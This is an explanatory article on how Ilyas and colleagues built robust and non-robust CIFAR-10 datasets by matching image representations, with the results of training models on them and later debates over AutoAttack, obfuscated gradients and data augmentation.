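# Robust and Non-Robust Datasets Built by Feature Matching, and What They Show About Learned Features

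## What are adversarial examples, and what makes a feature robust or non-robust?

Robust and non-robust datasets are altered versions of ordinary image collections, used to find out which patterns a neural network relies on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* to test an explanation of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Their explanation is that such changes can succeed because they alter patterns that predict an image's label but that people cannot see.

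### Image classifiers and two datasets

An image classifier takes an image and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its input is a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous one. The last layer before the output is the representation layer, and g(x) denotes its activations for an image x. A linear classifier then computes a weighted sum of these activations for each class, and the network outputs the class with the largest sum.

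Standard training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the correct labels. It uses the training images without altering them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network labels correctly. The test images are not used in training.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

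The other common dataset is Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet collection of photographs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used it because training robust models on all of ImageNet was difficult and took a lot of computation. Restricted ImageNet merges related ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The dog class alone includes 118 of the original classes.

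### Small changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set, a network trained on ImageNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

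Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, yet about half still received the right label. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large left none correct. Adversarial examples made for one model also fooled others, a property called transfer. About 20% of the digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one, while larger random noise caused the smaller network no errors. Some examples even fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data.

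There are two standard measures of the size of a change to an image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that an attacker's change may have.

The two norms permit different changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a change of half the full range to one number, or of about 0.009 to all 3,072 at once. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, another common choice, allows a change of about 0.03 to every number at once. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a change to one corner pixel and an equal change across the whole image have the same size under the ℓ∞ norm, though they look quite different to a person. Both norms are stand-ins for "looks the same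 to people", chosen largely because they are easy to compute with.

### PGD and adversarial training

The usual way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out, one step is

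x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x(t), y)) ]

Here L is the loss for the correct label y, ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the image to the nearest allowed point if a step takes it outside the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign. To push the image towards a particular wrong class, the attacker lowers the loss for that class.

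PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better, though isolated points with much higher loss may still exist.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD to find changes that raise the loss as far as possible, then updates the network to reduce the loss on the changed images. Formally, it looks for weights θ that minimise

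E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data and δ is the change to the image. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size ε/5, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the accuracy that a model keeps on test images under attack with a stated budget.

### Defect of the model or pattern in the data?

Before 2019, most explanations treated adversarial examples as aberrations. Szegedy and colleagues described them as improbable "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling almost never hits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed them to models behaving nearly linearly on high-dimensional inputs. If a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, then changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its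 weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, so many invisible changes can add up to a large shift in the output.

Tanay and Griffin objected that the original sum also grows with n, so the relative effect need not grow. When they enlarged digit images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before. They proposed overfitting as the cause. A class boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, and so pass very close to the images without reducing accuracy. Stronger regularisation, which penalises needlessly complex solutions, removed the most severe cases in their linear classifiers. However, overfitting alone does not easily explain transfer, since networks trained on separate images should not overfit in the same way.

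A geometric account avoids that difficulty. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet an attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that for this dataset in n dimensions, any model with a fixed error rate must have errors within a distance of order 1/√n of a typical point, whatever causes the errors.

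Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Under mild conditions on the architecture, a single gradient step can reverse the network's decision on a typical input x of d numbers. The step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the input's ℓ2 norm, so it shrinks relative to the input as d grows. Because these networks are untrained, their errors cannot come from learned patterns. The theorem does not settle whether the perturbations that fool trained networks are of the same kind.

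Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples instead come from predictive signals in the data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any signal that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Some of these signals are so faint that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them. On this account, an adversarial change towards "cat" adds a signal that does go with cats in the dataset. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data will pick up similar signals. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that high dimension may set some limits on robustness, but noted that it cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on real images. They also allowed that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

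### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues formalized the proposal for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from an image to a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks or one activation in a network's representation layer. They scaled every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that multiplying a feature by a constant cannot make it seem more predictive.

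A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label, so its average measures how well the feature predicts the label. With the scaling above, the average cannot exceed 1. If the average is negative, −f is the useful feature.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

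The minimum is taken inside the average because the attacker may choose a different change for each image. A robust feature still agrees with the correct label on average after the worst allowed change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images but fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label on average. Critics soon pointed out that these definitions also admit some contrived cases, because a feature can be any function.

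Nothing in standard training favours robust features. Suppose a classifier adds up its features with weights w_f and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues considered is the negative of the average of y times that total. When the two classes are equally common, it reduces to

loss = − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

The standard training loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness and does not include the allowed changes δ. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight on a feature in proportion to how well it predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust. Adversarial training instead minimizes the worst-case loss over the allowed changes, so giving weight to a non-robust feature can raise the loss.

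### A two-feature example

A small example shows how the more accurate feature can be the non-robust one. Each input has two coordinates and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate, x1, equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. The second, x2, always equals 0.1y. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2 (the ℓ∞ budget).

The scaled features are f1 = x1 and f2 = 10·x2. The usefulness of f1 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the usefulness of f2 is 1.0 because f2 always equals y. The worst attack moves both coordinates by 0.2 against the label, which lowers the average of y·f1 to 0.6. It also changes x2 from 0.1y to −0.1y, so the average of y·f2 falls to −1.0.

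| | f1 = x1 | f2 = 10·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Clean accuracy, using only this feature's sign | 90% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, using only this feature's sign | 90% | 0% |

A standard classifier can fail under attack even when it gives substantial weight to the robust feature. If the weights have a fixed ℓ2 norm, minimising the simple loss sets them in the ratio 0.8 to 1.0. The resulting model classifies every clean input correctly but misclassifies every attacked one. Adversarial training with the same loss sets the weight on f2 to zero, giving 90% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

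Robustness also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε, the usefulness of f2 under attack is 1 − 10ε. At ε = 0.05 this is 0.5, so f2 counts as robust.

The example simplifies an earlier one from Tsipras and colleagues, which spreads the fragile signal over many coordinates. Each is only weakly related to the label, but their average predicts it almost perfectly. One further coordinate is robust and matches the label with probability p. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of at most e on clean inputs has robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p), provided the attacker can shift each weak coordinate by at least twice its average value. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. This conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the particular distribution.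 Ilyas and colleagues gave another distribution in which standard training also learns a non-robust feature, yet a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists.

Real models tend to lose some clean accuracy when they gain robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones. The 20 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 averaged 91.8% clean accuracy and 76.4% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points below that of standard models with the same or a similar architecture. This gap could arise because robust models give up some predictive features, or because robust training is a harder problem that needs more data. Testing these explanations separately requires control over which features a training set contains. Nobody can list the features of a photograph as one can list x1 and x2, so Ilyas and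 colleagues used the representation layers of trained networks to choose them.

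## How is an image built to match a network's internal representation?

Ilyas and colleagues treated the activations in a network's representation layer as all the features the network uses, since its final classifier takes only these activations as input. They then used feature matching, which changes the pixels of one image until its activations are close to those of another. Repeating this for every training image gives a new training set that keeps the features that network uses and, as far as possible, removes the others.

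### The goal as an equation

The network that supplies the features is the reference model. If F is the set of activations in its representation layer, the new dataset should satisfy

E_new[ y · f(x) ] = E_original[ y · f(x) ] for every feature f in F

E_new[ y · f(x) ] = 0 for every other feature f

In the new dataset, features that the reference model uses should predict the label as well as they did in the original dataset, and no other features should predict it. The result is the robust dataset, D_R, if the reference model was trained adversarially, or the matched non-robust dataset, D_NR, if it was trained in the standard way. Ilyas and colleagues built D_NR as a control, using the same procedure and changing only the reference model.

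Model distillation was already an easier way to pass one network's behaviour to another. It changes the loss or the labels so that a new network imitates an old one. Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training images, so if a new model turned out robust, the cause had to be the data.

### The algorithm

Each new image starts from two images in the original training set. The target image x, with label y, supplies the representation and the label. The start image supplies the pixels at which the optimisation begins. The algorithm looks for an image x_r that minimises

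‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where g gives the reference model's representation. In pseudocode:

```
build_dataset(D, g, step_size, steps):
    new_D = empty
    for each (x, y) in D:
        z = an image drawn at random from D, ignoring y
        repeat steps times:
            v = gradient of ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂ with respect to the pixels of z
            z = z − step_size · v / ‖v‖₂
            clip every number in z to the range [0, 1]
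        add (z, y) to new_D
    return new_D
```

Every step has the same length, as in PGD with an ℓ2 budget. Clipping keeps the result a valid image. The reference model's weights stay fixed. The stored label is the target's original label, even if the reference model misclassifies the target.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 steps of ℓ2 length 0.1. One such step, if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by about 0.002, or about half a brightness level in an ordinary image file. For Restricted ImageNet, they took 2,000 steps of length 1.

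The algorithm has no perturbation budget. A thousand steps of 0.1 could cover a distance of 100, while the two most distant points in the space of CIFAR-10 images are only √3072 ≈ 55 apart, so the optimisation can replace the start image completely. D_rand and D_det, two other datasets from the same work, instead use adversarial changes with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

Building a CIFAR-10 version takes 50 million gradient computations, 1,000 for each of 50,000 images. Standard training computes one gradient per image in each pass over the data, so the construction takes about as much computation as 1,000 passes. It is equivalent to about 125 passes of adversarial training with seven attack steps, which needs eight gradients per image. Each image can be built independently, so the work can be done in batches. With 500 images per batch, it takes 100,000 batched steps. Ilyas and colleagues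 published their CIFAR-10 datasets, so others can train on them without repeating this computation.

### What the start image is for

The optimisation directly enforces the first half of the goal. No activation can differ by more than the distance between the two representations, so if that distance is small, each activation's correlation with the label stays nearly the same.

The second half is harder, because Ilyas and colleagues had no access to features outside the representation layer. They approximated it by choosing the start image x₀ independently of y. Suppose that matching leaves some outside feature f unchanged, so that f(x_r) = f(x₀). Then

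E[ y · f(x_r) ] = E[ y · f(x₀) ] = E[ y ] · E[ f(x₀) ] = 0

Because x₀ and y are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is zero because features are scaled to have mean 0. In a real dataset the average will not be exactly zero. With two classes and 50,000 images, chance would typically leave a correlation of about 1/√50,000, or 0.004.

Independence also means that some start images will share the target's class, about one in ten in CIFAR-10. Excluding them would spoil the construction, because an image that looked like a cat would then never carry the label "cat", and a model could learn something about the label from that rule.

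The derivation assumes that matching leaves features outside the representation unchanged, which Ilyas and colleagues stated but did not test directly. A small change δ to the pixels changes a feature f by roughly ∇f · δ, where ∇f is the feature's gradient. This is zero only if δ is perpendicular to the gradient. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, but two features that predict the same label may well respond to the same pixels, so matching one could change the other too.

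The goal cannot be met literally. The average of two matched activations is itself a feature, and it can stay useful even though it is not one of the listed activations. The second line of the equation therefore makes sense only for features that do not depend on the representation. Standard training on D_R indirectly checks how well the approximation works. If matching had carried many non-robust features into D_R, the trained model should have learned them and been fragile.

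### Matching in the two-feature example

The earlier example, with robust coordinate x1 and fragile coordinate x2, shows what a perfect construction would do. In that example, adversarial training uses only x1, so the robust reference model's representation is g(x) = x1.

In a simple example, the target is (1, 0.1) with label +1 and the start image is (−1, −0.1). Matching x1 moves the first coordinate to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (1, −0.1) with label +1. Matching x2 instead gives (−1, 0.1), also with label +1. Doing this for the whole dataset gives the following values.

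| | Original data | D_R (match x1) | D_NR (match x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of f1 = x1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Usefulness of f2 = 10·x2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The D_NR column is idealised, because a standardly trained model in this example uses both coordinates. With the weights found earlier, in the ratio 0.8 to 1.0, its score is

h = 0.8·x1 + 10·x2

Suppose this score is the whole representation. The start image scores −1.8 and the target scores 1.8. The gradient of h is (0.8, 10), so each step moves x2 12.5 times as far as x1. Matching ends near (−0.97, 0.26), after a total change of only 0.36. x1 is still close to its starting value, but x2 has changed sign. Over the whole dataset, the usefulness of x1 falls from 0.8 to about 0.01, although the reference model relies on it heavily. A small change in x2 isn't enough to match the robust reference model's representation, so x1 has to move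 the full distance of 2.

The result depends on how tightly the representation constrains the image. If the representation held x1 and x2 as separate activations, an exact match would reproduce the target. Real representation layers usually have far fewer activations than an image has numbers, so many different images can share almost the same representation. Gradient descent tends to find one that is easy to reach from the start image.

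### Why D_R looks right and D_NR looks mislabelled

Images in D_R come to resemble their targets, so their labels look right. Images in D_NR still mostly resemble their start images, whose classes are random, so about nine in ten CIFAR-10 images in D_NR appear to have the wrong label. For example, an image that looks like a truck may be labeled "frog" because its activations match those of a frog photograph.

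Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied this difference with the same objective in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They used ResNet-50 networks, a common 50-layer convolutional design, trained on Restricted ImageNet and the full ImageNet. For a standard network, they could change a photograph to match the representation of a completely different one while it still looked nearly identical to the original. For a robust network, the resulting image shared the target's main visual features but was not an exact copy. This held for different starting images.

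They also limited how far the resulting image could move from the start image. The standard network's representation came close to the target's within a small limit, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was far larger than the budget used in its adversarial training.

The network's output depends only on the representation. If a change within the budget could give a truck the same representation as a correctly classified frog, the network would classify the truck as a frog, and the attack would succeed. So wherever the network is robust, matching the representation of an image from another class requires a change larger than the budget.

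That argument explains why the result is far from the start image, but not why it resembles the target, since a large change could still look like noise. The evidence for the resemblance comes from experiments. When Engstrom and colleagues kept the result so close to the start image that it could not match the target well, some of the target's visible features still appeared. Matching also recovered images from ImageNet classes that the network had never seen, and even structured random patterns. They suggested that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, which pushes it towards the features that people use. They judged the resemblance from example images, so separate experiments are needed to test whether people can recognise matched images.

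Robust training also does not make the reference model perfectly robust. The robust Restricted ImageNet model in these experiments lost about ten percentage points of accuracy when attacked at the perturbation budget used in its training. Some of its features are therefore still fragile, and D_R may contain them too.

### Starting from noise

A random starting photograph has visible content of its own. Ilyas and colleagues also built CIFAR-10 versions of both datasets starting from Gaussian noise, which has none. This took 10,000 steps per image instead of 1,000, for a total of 500 million gradient computations for the full set.

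| | Start from another training image | Start from noise |
|---|---|---|
| D_R | Resembles the target | Resembles the target |
| D_NR | Mostly resembles the start image | Does not resemble the target |

Noise is also independent of the label, so for balanced classes the argument about outside features still applies. For D_R, starting from noise instead of a photograph made little difference to how the images looked or to the clean accuracy of new models. For D_NR, however, new models trained on the noise-based version were far less accurate on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that a distribution shift may be the cause, since a model trained on images that look nothing like photographs has to classify photographs at test time. Starting from a photograph avoids much of this problem because the D_NR image stays close to a natural one.

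The noise results also help explain why D_NR images don't look like their targets. The visible object in an ordinary D_NR image comes from the start image. When the start image is noise, matching a standard network's representation does not produce a recognisable picture of the target.

### Earlier work on representation inversion

Feature matching adapts an older technique for finding out what a network's activations retain about an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and used gradient descent to find an image x that minimised

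‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x)

where Φ is the representation and x₀ is the image to recover. The term R(x) is a prior, a penalty on images that look unnatural. One part of it penalised extreme pixel values, and another penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

The network took images of 227 by 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers, and reduced each to a final code of 1,000 numbers. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like blurred versions of the original photograph. Those from the deepest layers were made up of similar parts, in one case several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes. The distance between the final codes of these reconstructions and the original's was still, on average, only 8.5% of the typical distance between the codes of different photographs.

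The images were recognisable in large part because of the prior. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the smoothness penalty by a factor of 100, the error in the final code fell to 5.3%. With a much weaker penalty, the inversions remained very accurate but barely resembled natural images. They concluded that the network had strong "non-natural confounders", meaning unnatural patterns that it could not distinguish from real content.

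Ilyas and colleagues left the prior out because they argued that priors added to make an explanation look sensible hide patterns that are predictive for a standard network. D_NR is meant to keep those patterns. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), a follow-up to the first inversion study, instead treated them as a problem. It noted that adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images, and suggested that making representations more regular might remove the problem. The results of Engstrom and colleagues fit that suggestion, since inverting robust networks gave recognisable images without any prior.

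Other researchers replaced the optimisation with a second network that learns to turn representations back into pixels. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) recovered colours and rough outlines even from a network's predicted class probabilities. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) applied the idea to robust representations. Such a decoder is less suitable for building D_NR because it adds its own prior, learned from real images, about what an image should look like.

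The closest forerunner of D_NR is *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), which altered a starting photograph to match a target image's representation while changing no colour value by more than 10 out of 255. In a test on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network never gave the altered image the starting photograph's class, and in 95% of cases it gave the target's. The target was not visible in the altered images. In representation space, the altered image was often the target's nearest neighbour, closer than any real photograph of the target's class.

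Sabour and colleagues found that 54% of the altered images also fooled other networks, but those networks usually did not assign the target's label. The match might therefore have been largely specific to one network, and it was not clear that a new network could learn from such images. Ilyas and colleagues gave each matched image the target's label, trained new models on a complete set of these images, and tested the models on unaltered photographs.

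### The contrast with dataset distillation

Dataset distillation also optimises the pixels of training images, but to compress the dataset. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang et al., 2018) reduced the 60,000 training images of MNIST to ten synthetic ones, one per digit. A network trained on these ten reached 94% accuracy, compared with 99% for the full dataset. Training on 100 synthetic CIFAR-10 images gave 54%, compared with 80% for the full dataset.

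Their simplest version considers a single training step. If θ₀ is the network's initial weights, η is the learning rate and S is the synthetic set, the method chooses S and η to minimise

L( real data; θ₀ − η · ∇L(S; θ₀) )

The expression after the semicolon gives the network's weights after one step of training on S. The method adjusts the synthetic pixels so that these weights work well on real data. The optimisation therefore simulates training the new model, whereas feature matching uses only a reference model that is already trained.

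The ten MNIST images worked for one set of initial weights. They often looked like noise because they encoded information about those weights as well as about the digits. Images optimised for many random initialisations looked more like their classes but were less effective for training. Training on 100 of them gave 80% accuracy on MNIST. For a linear model with D inputs and one training step, Wang and colleagues proved that matching the result of training on the full dataset from any starting weights takes at least D synthetic examples. D_R and D_NR avoid this limit on compression by keeping one image for each original.

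Ilyas and colleagues described dataset distillation as encoding the weights of a trained model directly in its inputs. This description fits a later method better than the original one, which has no target weights and measures only the loss on real data. In the later method, *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network briefly on synthetic images, compared its weights with those of networks trained on real data, and adjusted the images to reduce the difference.

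Dataset distillation and feature matching have since become more similar. *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (2026) describes distillation as typically aligning some feature of the synthetic data with the same feature of the original data, which is close to what feature matching does. But distillation tries to preserve accuracy with as few images as possible, while feature matching keeps the number of images fixed and controls which features predict the label.

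Training on D_R or D_NR could still have indirectly copied the reference model's weights. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained new models with other architectures and got the same results. Weights from one architecture have no direct counterpart in another, so in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) ruled out weight copying. They accepted that the new models may copy the reference model's features, since the datasets were built for that purpose.

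## How accurate and how robust are models trained on the matched images?

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on each matched dataset with standard training, then tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Networks trained on D_R or D_NR classified most of these images correctly. Those trained on D_R also kept some of their accuracy under attack, though far less than adversarially trained networks do. Later researchers have disagreed about why they fall short.

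### The 2019 results

The reference models and the main new models were ResNet-50 networks. The attack was PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 or 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, D_R started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
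| Standard, D_R started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, D_NR started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, D_NR started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The caption of the original table attributes robustness to the features of a "standard model". This must be an error for "robust model", since training on the datasets built from a standard model gave almost no robustness.

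Training on D_R instead of the original images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget, and from zero to 21.85% at the larger one. Both models were trained in the standard way and differed only in routine settings such as the learning rate, so the improvement must come mainly from the images. Clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points.

The model trained on D_NR, the control dataset, was as fragile as an ordinary model. The robustness therefore depends on having a robust reference model, and does not come from feature matching alone or a side effect of it, such as blurred fine detail.

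The model trained on D_NR classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%, even though most of its training images look mislabelled. It could not have learned to do this from the visible objects in those images, because they are unrelated to the labels. However, D_NR keeps whatever features the standard reference model uses, and these may include some robust ones, so the 87.68% does not measure what non-robust features can do alone.

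For D_NR, starting from noise instead of a photograph cut clean accuracy by 42 points. For D_R, it made little difference to clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy at the larger budget from 21.85% to 29.40%. One possible reason is that a start photograph leaves behind fragile patterns of its own. Another is that the noise version had ten times as many optimisation steps, which may have produced closer matches. Ilyas and colleagues gave only one figure for each dataset, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

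The model trained on D_R images initialized from photographs fell further behind the adversarially trained model as the perturbation budget grew. Its robust accuracy was 58% of the adversarially trained model's at a budget of 0.25 and 31% at 0.5.

### Stronger attacks and other architectures

A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. To check for this, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD on a D_R model for up to 2,500 steps and tried many step sizes. They also ran 1,000 steps with a different loss, which Carlini and Wagner had designed for attacks. It depends on the difference

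z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k

where z_k is the network's score for class k and y is the correct class. The attack succeeds when the difference falls below zero.

Robust accuracy settled at 48.27% with both losses, and no attack or step size lowered it by more than two points. The noise-started D_R has the same robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25, so these checks may have used that version.

The robustness that D_R provides is not specific to ResNet-50 either, since new models with other architectures gave the same results.

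### Where the robustness is lost

Ilyas and colleagues attacked the D_R model on three sets of images, each with a budget of 0.25, to find out why it fell short. Under attack, it correctly classified 77.33% of images from the D_R training set, 62.49% of new images made by applying the same matching procedure to the test set, and 48.27% of ordinary test photographs.

The drop of about 15 points between the training images and the new matched images is a generalisation gap, because the model's robustness was partly specific to the images it had seen. The further drop of about 14 points is due to distribution shift, since the model had learned only from matched images, which differ systematically from photographs.

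These two drops do not account for the whole shortfall. Even on its own training images, the D_R model misclassified more than one in five under attack. The adversarially trained model did better on attacked photographs it had never seen, classifying 82.48% correctly. More matched images might narrow the generalisation gap, but the errors on training images come from something about D_R or standard training.

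### AutoAttack and misleading gradients

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, argued that much of the apparent robustness from training on D_R was not real. They tested the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Three of the attacks follow gradients, with different losses and search methods. The fourth, Square, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs.

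Tsilivis and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the D_R dataset that Ilyas and colleagues published. They used ℓ2 budgets of 64/255 and 128/255 (about 0.25 and 0.5). The results below are averages over three training runs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε ≈ 0.5 | AutoAttack, ε ≈ 0.25 | AutoAttack, ε ≈ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 65.3% | 63.7% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
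| AlexNet | 57.1% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| VGG11 | 68.4% | 47.5% | 26.3% | 6.9% |
| ResNet20 | 72.4% | 35.7% | 7.2% | 0.2% |

PGD barely reduced the simple network's accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it almost to zero. Tsilivis and colleagues also built their own D_R from a reference model trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The simple network trained on this dataset had 52.9% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

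The individual attacks in AutoAttack show why PGD failed. On that second dataset, the attack that used the ordinary training loss left the simple network with 52.2% accuracy, while Square, which searches randomly without using gradients, left it with 0.03%. If random search finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses, the gradients are misleading, a problem called obfuscated gradients.

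Tsilivis and colleagues attributed it to overconfidence. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the class scores is

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k

Suppose the correct class's score is 20 higher than any other. Each wrong class then has a probability of at most e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds the correct class's probability, p_y, to exactly 1, and the computed gradient for that class becomes zero. The gradients for the other classes are tiny, and rounding errors can distort the direction that PGD follows, even though there may still be an adversarial example close by.

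AutoAttack partly avoids this problem by using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

− (z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the network far more confident but leaves this loss unchanged.

The training curves fit the overconfidence explanation. As training on D_R continued, the gradients at correctly classified test images shrank towards zero, while the loss and gradients at misclassified images grew. The network was extremely confident about nearly every test image, whether or not it was right. In an adversarially trained network, the loss fell for both groups, and the network was less confident than its accuracy justified.

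The disagreement more likely comes from differences in how the two groups trained their networks than from overconfidence. The Carlini–Wagner loss also uses score differences, so its gradient does not vanish when a network becomes confident, yet in 2019 it gave Ilyas and colleagues the same 48.27% as ordinary PGD.

### The effect of data augmentation

Data augmentation makes small random changes to training images, such as flips or shifts of a few pixels, each time they pass through the network. Ilyas and colleagues used it when training on CIFAR-10 versions of D_R and D_NR, but Tsilivis and colleagues did not. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much augmentation matters. They trained networks on a version of D_R built from an ℓ2-robust reference model and measured the networks' robustness with AutoAttack, using budgets of 0.5 for ℓ2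 and 4/255 for ℓ∞.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Shifted crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Augmentation raised clean accuracy by less than five points but more than doubled robust accuracy. With all three kinds of augmentation, robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was 20.76%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD at the same budget. The modest robustness reported in 2019 therefore appears to be real.

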